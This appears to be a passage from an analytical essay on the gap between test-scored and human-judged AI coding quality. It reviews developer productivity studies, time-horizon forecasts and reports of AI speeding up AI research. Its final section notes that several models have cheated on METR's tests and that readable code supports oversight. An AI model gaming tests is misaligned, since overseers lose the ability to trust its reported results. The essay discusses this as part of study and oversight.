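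Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. They had to meet their own projects' standards, so the measured time included reviewing and correcting the AI's code, which is not part of a benchmark score. Because tasks were randomly assigned, the study is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the studies of merged code. But it covers few people, unusually demanding projects and tools that are well over a year old.

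METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

Both estimates probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and many participants held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks AI would have helped with most. Developers had also begun running agents in the background while doing something else, which makes the time spent on one task hard to define. The slowdown of early 2025 has probably gone, but METR can't say how large the speed-up is.

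### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools, so the study's results are closer to a best case than an average.

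| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests per developer rose 2.09 times, but AI didn't necessarily cause all of that. Developers chose when to start using AI, and other things at the company changed in the same months. The study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used coworkers' output in the same month to account for company-wide changes. Its main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46 times. Other methods gave smaller estimates, one of which was not statistically significant.

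The typical pull request grew, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. But bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 2.1 times for new features, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or for new ones that AI had introduced.

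The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but this means the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts are more reassuring, since they made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-written code.

The stable revert rate is notable because human review declined so much. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Because review coverage also fell, roughly nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review. If AI had been producing many obviously broken changes, reverts should have risen, although automated reviewers may have caught some of those changes. But teams rarely revert a working change because it is hard to read or badly organised,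 so the study provides very little evidence about judged quality.

Adopting AI also raised output more in newer repositories, by about 44% in those created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. METR's 2025 trial used old, large projects, which may partly explain why it found a slowdown.

### More activity than releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied output at the point where software reaches its users. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary of their work, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. If the two figures applied to the same projects, each release would involve a little over twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3).

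Poor code could explain this if much of the additional activity is repairing or replacing what agents wrote. The evidence from merged code doesn't support that as the main cause. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found only 13 additional fixes per thousand merges, far too few to make up much of the additional activity, and He and colleagues found no rise in the revert rate. However, both studies would miss work that developers abandon before opening a pull request, and the gradual slowdown from code that is difficult to change.

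Limited time for review is better documented. At the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load doubled, and AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge. The company kept merging by letting more code through without human review. Volunteer projects may be less willing to do that, and a queue of unreviewed changes would raise activity without raising releases. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found less strain across 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without AI were reviewed by a human other than the author, and the rate for those with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it probably comes from a few very prolific people.

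Developers may also be giving agents work that matters less. When requesting a change takes almost no effort, people will ask for minor features and tidying that they would once have skipped. This would increase activity without giving anyone a reason to publish a new version. It would also make agents' code look safer after merging, because minor, well-defined changes break fewer things. The growth in features and bug fixes at He and colleagues' company counts against this explanation there, though their categories don't measure how valuable a change was.

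Weak demand would produce the same pattern even if all the new code were excellent. Users of a mature library may not want three times as many features, and a project may release new versions on a fixed schedule however much code its developers write. The flat downloads fit this explanation, but they also fit low-value work or poor-quality code.

Several of these causes probably operate together, and how much each contributes can't be determined from the totals. A better study would follow individual changes from the first commit to a release and record where and why any of them stalled. The difference between 180% and 30% is good evidence that coding activity overstates the benefit to users, though it is poor evidence that judged quality is falling behind.

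### Quality from one model generation to the next

To measure the trend gap in real projects, researchers would need to follow the quality of AI-written code in the same projects as models improve. The closest study is by He and colleagues, whose 28 months of data cover the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. However, the company's records don't show which model each developer used, and AI use grew every month. As a check, the researchers tested a made-up release date in August 2025, when none of these models came out, and found as large an effect on output as at the real dates. They therefore couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of heavier use. They also measured quality only by merges, reverts and later fixes.

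AIDev has a similar limitation, because its labels identify the product, and the model behind a product can change. Rahman and colleagues do report one hint of improvement. Over the whole period, Devin's lines changed about as soon as human ones, but among pull requests merged from mid-May 2025, a line from Devin was 39% less likely than a human line to change at any given moment. A better model could explain this, but so could easier tasks, different projects or the shorter time anyone had to change the newer code.

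A convincing time series would record the model version behind each change and apply the same measures to human code in every period. It would also need regular blind reviews of a sample of merged changes, because maintainers often object to code that works, and tracking fixes, reverts and survival mostly detects failures.

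## What the gap implies for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters often extend the trend in test-based time horizons to estimate when AI systems could take over software engineering or AI research. Tests can't check much of that work, so AI will probably take it over later than the trend suggests. The delay depends more on the trend gap than on the level gap.

### How much delay each gap causes

Suppose models' test-based horizons are always seven times their judged horizons, which is about the ratio between the two averages in METR's maintainer study. Seven is about 2^2.8, so the judged horizon is about 2.8 doublings behind. If both horizons double every four months, the judged horizon reaches any given length about 11 months (2.8 × 4) after the test-based horizon does. If both double every seven months, the delay is about 20 months at every length.

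Now suppose the checkable horizon doubles every four months and the judged one every eight. The target is six doublings above today's checkable horizon, for example 768 hours (about 19 weeks of full-time work) if today's horizon is 12 hours. The checkable horizon reaches that target in 24 months. The judged horizon has to double 8.8 times, which takes about 70 months.

In general,

delay = g × J + n × (J − T)

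where g is the number of doublings by which the judged horizon is behind today, n is the number of doublings from today's checkable horizon to the target, and J and T are the doubling times of the judged and checkable horizons. With no trend gap, J equals T and the second part disappears. Otherwise the delay grows with the distance to the target. The table shows the delay in months for a sevenfold gap today. The figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

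| Doubling times | Target 3 doublings away | 6 doublings away | 10 doublings away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 4 months | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Checkable 4, judged 6 | 23 | 29 | 37 |
| Checkable 4, judged 8 | 34 | 46 | 62 |

The middle row is closest to METR's maintainer study, in which, measured in log-odds, merge rates improved about two-thirds as fast as pass rates. But METR had only weak evidence that the two rates improved at different speeds, so the first row could also be right.

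A constant gap causes a shorter delay if progress accelerates. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the sevenfold gap delays the target six doublings away by about five months instead of 11.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long, but that correcting them would move forecasts by only about a year. The post's own dates move by 10 to 14 months if growth is accelerating and by 20 months if the doubling time is constant. The choice between those two growth assumptions matters more. The 50% horizon reaches 125 years in July 2032 with a constant doubling time, and in December 2029 with one accelerating curve. METR's data fit both curves about equally well. In the comments, people who work with METR disputed the tenfold correction, and one had a model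 that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Even if the correction is wrong, the comparison helps show how differently a change of level and a change of growth rate affect forecasts.

### Shorter timelines despite poor taste

In the Redwood Research post on easily checked software tasks, Ryan Greenblatt shortened his timelines in April 2026, even though he thinks AI systems' taste is improving slowly. He estimated that 50% horizons are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks when tasks need few new ideas and an agent can check them easily and cheaply. He had expected a factor of four, and he thinks a factor well over 100 is plausible.

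Twenty times Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. Greenblatt estimated a month to several years for public models in March 2026, assuming good agent software and a budget similar to the cost of human labour. He expected years to decades by the end of 2026. The task length at which agents succeed 90% of the time would be much shorter, more like hours or days.

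He thinks horizons are two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work than on METR's tasks. Horizons on the most easily checked work would then be 40 to 60 times longer than on ordinary company work. That difference is between five and six doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling. He doesn't think the smaller gap, between METR's tasks and company work, is growing rapidly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* suggests it has grown at OpenAI.

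Greenblatt raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. By full automation he means that firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%. His median date was early 2031 for a slightly weaker milestone, at which a leading company would be better off firing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020.

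He gave several reasons for the change:

- Agents completed large, difficult projects sooner than he had expected, so he raised his estimate of their general ability.
- On easily checked tasks, each doubling of the horizon seems to take less time than the one before. An agent that can notice and repair its own mistakes can keep making progress on a project of almost any length.
- Great skill at these tasks might speed up AI research, which would speed up all later progress.
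- Better agent software could get a lot more out of existing models.

The second reason doesn't obviously extend to judged work, because an agent that can't tell a good design from a bad one can't reliably notice its mistakes. The third depends on how much of AI research is easy to check, and Greenblatt thinks not that much is at present. His argument is therefore compatible with a large trend gap. He expects fast, tireless engineers with mediocre taste to be valuable even if people still have to supply the ideas.

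Greenblatt describes his numbers as unstable, and they have moved in both directions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he roughly halved his probability of full automation within three years. In the title of a later post, which 80,000 Hours lists in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he says he would "radically shorten" his timelines if Anthropic's Mythos model had really made employees four times as productive.

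### Why large projects may take longer

Other people see weak judgement as a reason to expect slower progress. *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* compares two software projects its author worked on. The first was Writely, which became Google Docs. Three people, including the author, built the first version in about one person-year, fixing problems as they came up. The author later led Scalyr, a company whose system for analysing computer logs took about 100 person-years. Engineers at Scalyr had to find single changes that would prevent whole categories of fault, and plan work that would last for years. The author says the skills that built Writely would have been useless for managing Scalyr, and often harmful.

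If that is generally true, long projects need other skills as well as more of the same one, and the accelerating growth in horizons that Greenblatt describes may slow when projects become large enough to need careful design. But large projects are often easier to divide than small ones, though dividing the work well also takes judgement.

The essay estimates that going from a two-hour horizon, roughly the best in late 2025, to 100 person-years takes about 16 doublings. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach that horizon around the start of 2035, and at four months, in the early 2030s. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 leaves 14 doublings, which would take until late 2030 at four months each. If the judged horizon is the one that matters, and it is seven times shorter and doubles every eight months, the date becomes 2037. These dates are not serious forecasts, but they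 show how much the timeline depends on the trend gap.

A commenter who does research on language models thought 100 person-years was the wrong target for AI research. In their experience, the average project takes three or four months, and even major ones rarely take more than nine. If so, AI could automate much of AI research before it could run the largest software projects.

Another argument for longer timelines is that developers can't easily reward good research judgement in training, because researchers may not know for years whether an idea was worth pursuing, and even peer review often gets it wrong. Developers can judge code quality without that delay, so they could close the gap there and still leave a large one in research.

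### Progress that nobody can use yet

Subjectively judged skills may also be improving steadily without yet producing useful results, as happened with the 14-requirement program. If models' research ideas are improving like this, a forecast based on how few of those ideas people can use today would be too pessimistic.

This view is hard to refute if its supporters can explain any lack of visible progress as hidden improvement. But it predicts that scores that give partial credit will rise before the work becomes useful. There is a little evidence of this for research taste. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans. The tasks were verifiable, so the results show good judgement only where someone could work out the right answer. Greenblatt had written in April that matching the taste of top human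 experts seemed at least several years away. Both claims can be true, because top experts may be much better than the ones P-Zero used.

### Allowing for the gap in a forecast

The AI Futures Project has changed how it deals with the difference between benchmarks and real work. Its 2025 model, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), used two methods to predict the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do any coding task that a leading AI company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

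One forecasting method extended METR's horizon trend but set a higher target because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Eli Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, but ten years on tasks like METR's. This 20-fold increase takes 4.3 doublings, which adds about 19 months at the model's assumed rate of 4.5 months per doubling. Part of the increase allows for the possibility that the people METR timed may be slower than the best engineers.

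The other method started from the date when AI would reach top human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. It then added time for each remaining difference between those tasks and real work. The table gives the median estimates of this added time, in months at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch is a forecasting company.

| Remaining difference | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
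|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests supplied, only a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The third row is the closest to the gap between checkable and judged work, and the forecasters' estimates for it differed by a factor of six. Lifland's own 80% interval ran from 0.8 to 45 months. The forecasters based their estimates on how much agents' RE-Bench scores fell when the agents could no longer make several attempts and keep the best. That drop measures how much an agent relies on a score while it works, but a program still grades the final result, so the method can't detect poor design or unreadable code. The method also has no separate trend for judged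 skills, and slow gains in those skills could delay progress on larger codebases and connected projects as well.

By 2026 the group's main milestone was the *automated coder*, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Agents' coding had improved faster than the two had expected.

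In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, stopped relying on time horizons alone, partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They gave the most weight to *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolated the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

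log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. With a doubling time of ten months, it would be early 2030.

Uplift is a better basis for this forecast than test scores because it already accounts for time lost to poor quality. If an engineer spends the afternoon tidying an agent's code, the uplift falls. But uplift is hard to measure. The group's data included surveys in which Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with a model from September 2025 and 4 with one from early 2026. The first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding agent and the second is a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable. Self-reports can also be badly wrong, as they were in METR's first trial of developers' speed.

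Brendan Halstead raised the possibility of a trend gap in which "epistemics and alignment" improve more slowly than technical skill. Roughly, this means models might not learn to reason soundly and do what people want as fast as they learn to code. If technical skill couldn't make up for this, the growth in uplift would slow.

### The doubled pace at Anthropic

The largest recent change in forecasts came from evidence about checkable work. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR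 found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's general capability index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index measures easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. METR also thinks the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. If the pace of improvement on the index doubles, the pace on subjectively judged work might also double, or it might not increase.

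In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) treated the estimate as a reason for much shorter timelines. They all now think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

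One method assumes that research taste will keep rising in line with general AI progress, and its extrapolation gives a date of July or September 2027. Taste is a judged skill and the evidence of faster progress comes from checkable tasks, so the method in effect assumes there is no trend gap. If taste improved half as fast, the remaining eight to ten months would become 16 to 20, and the date would move to between March and July 2028. The delay is under a year because the forecasters think the target is already close. A trend gap would matter much more to someone who expects many more doublings.

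In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz is somewhat more doubtful. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to the METR report.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to double the company's overall progress.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
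2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers must speed up further to keep the same pace. Cotra's final estimate is about 10 times.

This estimate is very sensitive to the size of the speed-up. If overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast, which METR considers possible, the first two steps would require researchers to work a little over twice as fast. Cotra notes that a speed-up of about 10 times is close to what Anthropic's staff report for themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts their average self-reported gain with the best internal model at about 12 times. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, so their agreement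 with the estimate does little to support it.

### AI systems as researchers

Direct tests of AI research are rarer than coding benchmarks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports one, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. We would expect this if engineering is ahead of judgement, but two cases can't establish a success rate, since zero successes out of two is consistent with a true rate as high as about 84%.

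Greenblatt saw a similar result on an AI research task where earlier work had already made most of the easy improvements. His agents made about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to investigate, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. They got much further on large software projects. Both kinds of work were easy to check, so the difference probably comes mainly from the research task's need for ideas.

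He also had agents do straightforward safety research projects that would have taken a person a day to a few weeks. The agents' poor judgement was the main obstacle, and he often made up for it by having them work much more thoroughly, including many low-value steps. Cheap labour can therefore replace some judgement, as long as the extra experiments are also cheap.

AI companies report much more automation, but they measured it themselves. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May 2026. It also says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. According to Help Net Security, more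 than half of the intern's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

None of these figures measures quality as people judge it. A company can merge code that its engineers had to correct, and the tasks that Claude leads may be the easiest to specify. If the ratings are consistent, the rise from under 1% to 26% suggests that people trust agents with more decisions than before. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary of METR's conclusions, one of which is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

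### Which parts of AI research need judgement

Work can be hard to check because checking takes a lot of time or resources, or because no good check exists. Greenblatt's post distinguishes several kinds of AI research work, and the table groups them by what makes them easy or hard.

| Work | Can an agent check it cheaply? |
|---|---|
| Writing a faster version of a precisely specified experiment | Yes, by comparing its output with a slow version known to be correct |
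| Building a well-specified internal tool | Mostly, with tests |
| Improving prompts or agent software | Yes, if a cheap and good benchmark exists |
| Speeding up a full-scale training run | No, because each check needs an expensive experiment |
| Building tasks for reinforcement learning | Only partly, because a flawed task can look reasonable |
| Choosing ideas and interpreting results | No, because it depends on taste |

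Better taste helps even with checks that take a lot of time or compute, because a researcher who can predict which experiments will fail can skip them. An agent that learned to write clean code wouldn't automatically gain this skill. If taste transfers as poorly between domains as Greenblatt thinks, trends in mergeability are weak evidence about trends in research taste, and a forecaster would need to measure the two separately.

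Work that agents can't check could limit how much they speed up research overall. Suppose 40% of researchers' time goes on work that agents can check, and agents make that part 20 times faster. The total time falls to 0.6 + 0.4/20 = 0.62 of what it was, so research becomes 1.6 times faster. Even if the checkable part took no time, research would be only 1.7 times faster. Greenblatt expects companies to run into a limit like this, but he thinks they may find ways to rearrange their work. If engineering took almost no time, a team could try a hundred small experiments instead of debating which three to run, and the share of work that needs judgement would shrink.

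### Code that only AI systems maintain

Maintainers' standards exist partly because people have to read the code. If agents did all the maintenance, some of those standards might stop mattering. Consistent formatting helps people navigate a file, for example, but an agent may manage without it. The experiments on later changes found little evidence that tangled structure hinders agents, at least over a few changes. The AI Futures Project's definition of an automated coder requires only that it be more useful to the company than its human programmers are, so it could meet the definition without writing code that a human maintainer would merge.

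The level gap from METR's maintainer study could therefore overstate the delay before that milestone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's two horizons were about 2.6 doublings apart. If half of those doublings came from standards that only human readers need, the remaining gap would be 1.3 doublings, or about five months at a four-month doubling time. The one-half share is only an illustration, because no study has sorted maintainers' objections this way.

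Many objections would remain. A hidden error, a bug fixed in one place but missed in another, or a security hole does harm no matter who maintains the code. Duplicated code can also cause problems when an agent updates one copy and overlooks the other. Longer programs take more compute to process.

People may also want to read code they don't maintain. Greenblatt's agents sometimes stopped before finishing and had to be pushed to continue, and several models have cheated on METR's tests. To catch such behaviour, a company needs code its staff can understand, or other AI systems it trusts to check the code. Readability would matter for this oversight even if it didn't affect how fast agents could work. Giving up readability might make automation arrive sooner, but the company would know less about what its software does.
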